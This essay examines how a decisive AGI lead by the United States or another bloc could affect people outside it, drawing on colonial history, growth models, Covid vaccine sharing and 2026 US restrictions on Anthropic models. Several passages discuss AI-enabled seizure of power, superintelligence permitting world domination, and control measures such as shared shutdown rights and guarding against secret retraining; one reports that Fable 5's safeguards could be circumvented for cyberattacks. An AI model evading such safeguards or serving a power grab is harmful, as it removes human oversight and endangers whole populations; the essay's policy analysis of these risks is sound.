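Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks the closest precedent for a very bad outcome is the effect of colonialism on indigenous societies. Colonisers took land and children and suppressed customs, and many communities could no longer support themselves in either the old way or the new one. Carvalho fears a similar loss of skills if AI makes learning seem pointless. A student who hears that a program now beats 85 per cent of human coders may not bother to learn to code, which makes the program even harder to compete with. He presents this as an unlikely worst case, and most of the essay is about the United States. The comparison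 with colonialism is more useful for understanding how people can lose their skills than for predicting how a democracy would treat foreigners.

His argument about labour applies more directly. Rulers and employers have had to care about workers' health and schooling because they needed the workers. If AI and robots did the work, that reason would disappear.

Nobody would force Africans to build roads that machines could build more cheaply. But outsiders would also lose the influence that the need for their labour gave some of them, such as the railway strikers of French West Africa and the miners of the Ruhr. Where rulers wanted land and had little use for the people on it, those people often fared worst, as in California in the 1850s and in Okinawa. The people of a country that has minerals or good sites for power plants, but no longer has useful workers, would be in a similar position.

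This may not happen quickly. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that the workers, factories and raw materials that American AI systems would need are mostly outside the United States. An AI could tell workers in an existing German factory how to build robots, and German companies might keep much of the profit if several AI companies were competing for their business. That would give industrial countries time to bargain. Countries with few factories would have less to offer, unless they had scarce minerals.

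AI could also make helping outsiders much more affordable. If the American economy grew tenfold and foreign aid kept its 2023 share of national income, aid would be about $700 billion a year, several times what PEPFAR has cost in its whole history. AI might make it cheaper to develop medicines or run a clinic, too. But PEPFAR was already cheap and was still easy to cut. Cheaper help would make generosity easier, but because legislators paid most attention to outsiders who cost their taxpayers money, it would also make neglect less noticeable at home.

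AI would probably weaken resistance, which is bad for outsiders. Resistance, or the fear of it, helped Iraqis get direct elections and Algerians get independence. Drones and automated surveillance would make an uprising easier to put down, and the ruling country would lose fewer lives doing it. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the systems helped prevent more. China also exports the technology, mostly to autocracies and weak democracies.

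Amodei sees no justification for using fully autonomous weapons against Americans and wants to ban their use inside the United States. He accepts that democracies may need them against foreign enemies. His argument for keeping these weapons away from citizens is good, but people living under foreign occupation would also want that protection, which his ban would not provide.

The effect on rivalry is the hardest to predict. Forethought's 2025 article describes how one country could end it through economic growth alone. Economies have usually grown at fairly steady rates, so an economy twice the size of another stays about twice the size if both grow at the same rate. After AGI, a country could use its output to make more robots and AI workers, which would produce more output, so a larger economy might also grow faster and widen its lead.

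Suppose one bloc produces 60 units a year and the rest of the world 40, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its output, starting at 6 per cent for the bloc and 4 per cent for the rest. After ten years the bloc would produce 150 units and the rest 67. After fifteen years the bloc would produce 600 and the rest 100, and the bloc's share of world output would have risen from 60 to 86 per cent. It would pass 90 per cent within another year.

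The model leaves out a good deal, and most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth that much. Countries that trade with one another also grow more like a single economy. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow everyone else on these terms unless AI first raised its share above half. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

The strongest objection is that other countries can copy technology. They can steal designs or take robots apart, and their companies will learn from using American AI. Forethought concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. It thinks the most likely way this could happen is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip restrictions against authoritarian countries.

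While that contest lasted, both sides would have reasons to court the countries in between, as the United States courted western Europe after 1947. Courtship can also bring pressure, and Wiaterek and Snoeij think poorer countries already feel pushed to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. If one bloc won, it would no longer need to win other countries' loyalty. It might also have less use for bases and client dictators, so people in places like Okinawa could benefit in some ways. For most outsiders, though, the spread of technology is probably better protection than the winner's goodwill, because it lets them refuse a bad offer.

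### Promises from a country that cannot lose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project might gain one if its AI quickly built superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The project could then disarm other countries and become a world government in practice, whatever its founders had intended.

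This creates a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because whoever makes it could later gain by breaking it. Suppose the leading country promises outsiders $100 billion a year. While the outsiders can do it $300 billion of harm, for example by withholding chipmaking equipment, it gains by paying. If its lead later reduces that harm to $10 billion, it gains $90 billion by stopping. The outsiders can foresee this, so they have little reason to believe even a sincere promise. A country with nuclear weapons might attack the leader's data centres before the lead became decisive, rather than give up its own AI programme in return for a promise.

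Governments usually make promises believable through treaties, inspections and a record of keeping their word. They can also put money in escrow, which they lose if they cheat. These methods work because the government would suffer if it broke the promise. Losing a deposit or facing a United Nations resolution would not make a completely dominant country keep its word.

One remaining protection is the leading country's domestic politics, which kept the United States to its date for leaving the Philippines although nobody could have forced it to go. Another is to divide control before the lead becomes decisive. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power outside the United States and letting every founding member shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of an encrypted AI model, which nobody could unlock unless two-thirds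 of the founders agreed. These measures would make it harder for the United States to break its promises to founders such as Britain or Japan, but they would give no control to countries outside the founding group, such as Nigeria.

A third possibility is to build the promise into the AI, so that it refuses orders to attack or coerce other countries. Forethought would forbid making the AI loyal to any single country or person. Building in the promise only works if nobody can secretly retrain the AI, and outsiders would need some way to check this.

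*AGI and World Government* recommends giving outsiders substantial benefits and believable reassurances, partly because they might otherwise steal the technology, take risks with their own AI or attack the project. These dangers are a much stronger reason to reassure China than to reassure Malawi, which can do none of these things.

### If an autocracy held the lead

A defender of democratic leadership can answer that all of this would be worse under a dictator. *AGI and World Government* makes part of this case by counting the people represented. Replacing one ruler with an electorate of a hundred million gives a say to a hundred million times as many people, while extending the vote to all eight billion multiplies that number by only another eighty. The paper also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be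 a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. Giving the whole world a vote might therefore make authoritarian government more likely.

The number of people represented shows how many views would influence decisions, but not how voters would treat everyone else. Universal suffrage in Britain did not prevent the Bengal famine of 1943. The survey is a better argument for keeping advanced AI under democratic control than for expecting democracies to be generous to people who cannot vote in them.

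The historical record gives outsiders a narrower reason to prefer a democracy, since the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century treated them far more brutally than democracies did. Democracies also sometimes corrected themselves, though often late, as France did over Algeria. Amodei adds that AI could make repression permanent, in which case nobody could correct a dictator's mistakes.

This assumes that a democracy would remain democratic. Amodei worries that an army of drones would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and Forethought's 2025 article discusses how a small group could use obedient AIs to seize power. If either happened in the United States, Americans would have no more say over their government than foreigners do. A country's courts and elections matter to people outside it mostly because they help prevent that outcome.

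### Covid vaccines in 2021

Covid vaccines tested how rich democracies share a new technology when their own voters want it too. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, planned to deliver about two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until mid-January 2022. At the end of 2021, roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. The World Health Organization had wanted every country to vaccinate 40 per cent of its people by then, but 92 of its 194 members missed the target.

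Rich countries had ordered early, and often ordered several times as many doses as they needed because nobody yet knew which vaccines would work. In August 2021 the World Health Organization asked them to delay third doses so that poorer countries could give first ones, but the United States, Britain and others went ahead. Although India, also a democracy, had promised much of COVAX's early supply, its government put its own voters first and stopped most exports that spring when a severe wave of infections hit.

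By late January 2022, the United States had donated about 400 million vaccine doses to more than 110 countries. Many doses from rich countries arrived close to their expiry dates, and in December 2021 alone poorer countries turned down more than 100 million. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about another 600,000 deaths would have been prevented that year if every country had reached the 40 per cent target. That figure comes from a model and depends on uncertain death counts in poor countries.

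China, a dictatorship, said it had supplied about two billion vaccine doses abroad by the end of the year. Most were sold, and Chinese vaccines protected less well than the best Western ones. China also had very few infections at home, which made exporting easier. Even so, its record is some evidence against the view that democracies are more generous.

Rich countries were more willing to donate vaccine doses than to share the ability to make them. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other protections on Covid products. The United States supported a suspension for vaccines in May 2021, but the European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted it. Members agreed on a much narrower measure in June 2022, when vaccines were no longer scarce. Opponents reasonably argued that factories and expertise mattered more than patents, but the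 companies with the most effective vaccines were also reluctant to teach others how to make them.

### Who could use the strongest models in 2026

Vaccines were scarce, so each dose sent abroad left one fewer at home. AI models can serve many more users at little extra cost, although computing power limits how many. Decisions in 2026 about foreign access to AI models depended more on security than on scarcity.

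In April Anthropic gave a small group of organisations, known as Project Glasswing, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The group was meant to repair the flaws before criminals could use them. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported in May that most of the companies were American, including Amazon and JPMorganChase. European banks and governments could not use the model to test their own defences.

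The US government went further on 12 June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the rule covered every country and foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes reports that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, and says officials gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

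The order made no exception for allies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those to lose access without notice (The Next Web, 2026). The British government asked for an exemption, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance". *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described the order as the first use of a "kill switch" that Europeans had feared. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) warned that foreign governments might decide not to rely on American AI. An Indian article, *AI in the grip of state control?* (Mint), pointed out that the United States had built its lead partly with foreign talent, and that the order also shut out foreign researchers at American laboratories.

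The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Anthropic would continue with a plan to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but that the department could withdraw access again. Anthropic and its American customers had also lost the use of the models, so it is hard to know whether a ban that hurt only foreigners would have ended so soon.

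CNBC's mid-July report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people who said the administration was now deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. A White House official said the White House did not approve private companies' releases. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) described the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

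The episode is only weak evidence about a decisive lead. The order lasted 18 days, and the danger it was meant to prevent was real enough that limiting access could have protected foreigners as well as Americans. Foreign governments also had other options. For example, the European Union could still use a cybersecurity model from OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, while it negotiated. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that governments would work with American technology where they could and build around it where they could not. A decisive lead would remove the option of building around it.

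The governments that complained most were also those with something to offer. In the week before the controls ended, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. The United Arab Emirates asked for trusted partners to have a say in the rules. Most African countries had no comparable bargaining power, and had never been offered the access that Washington and its allies were largely arguing about.
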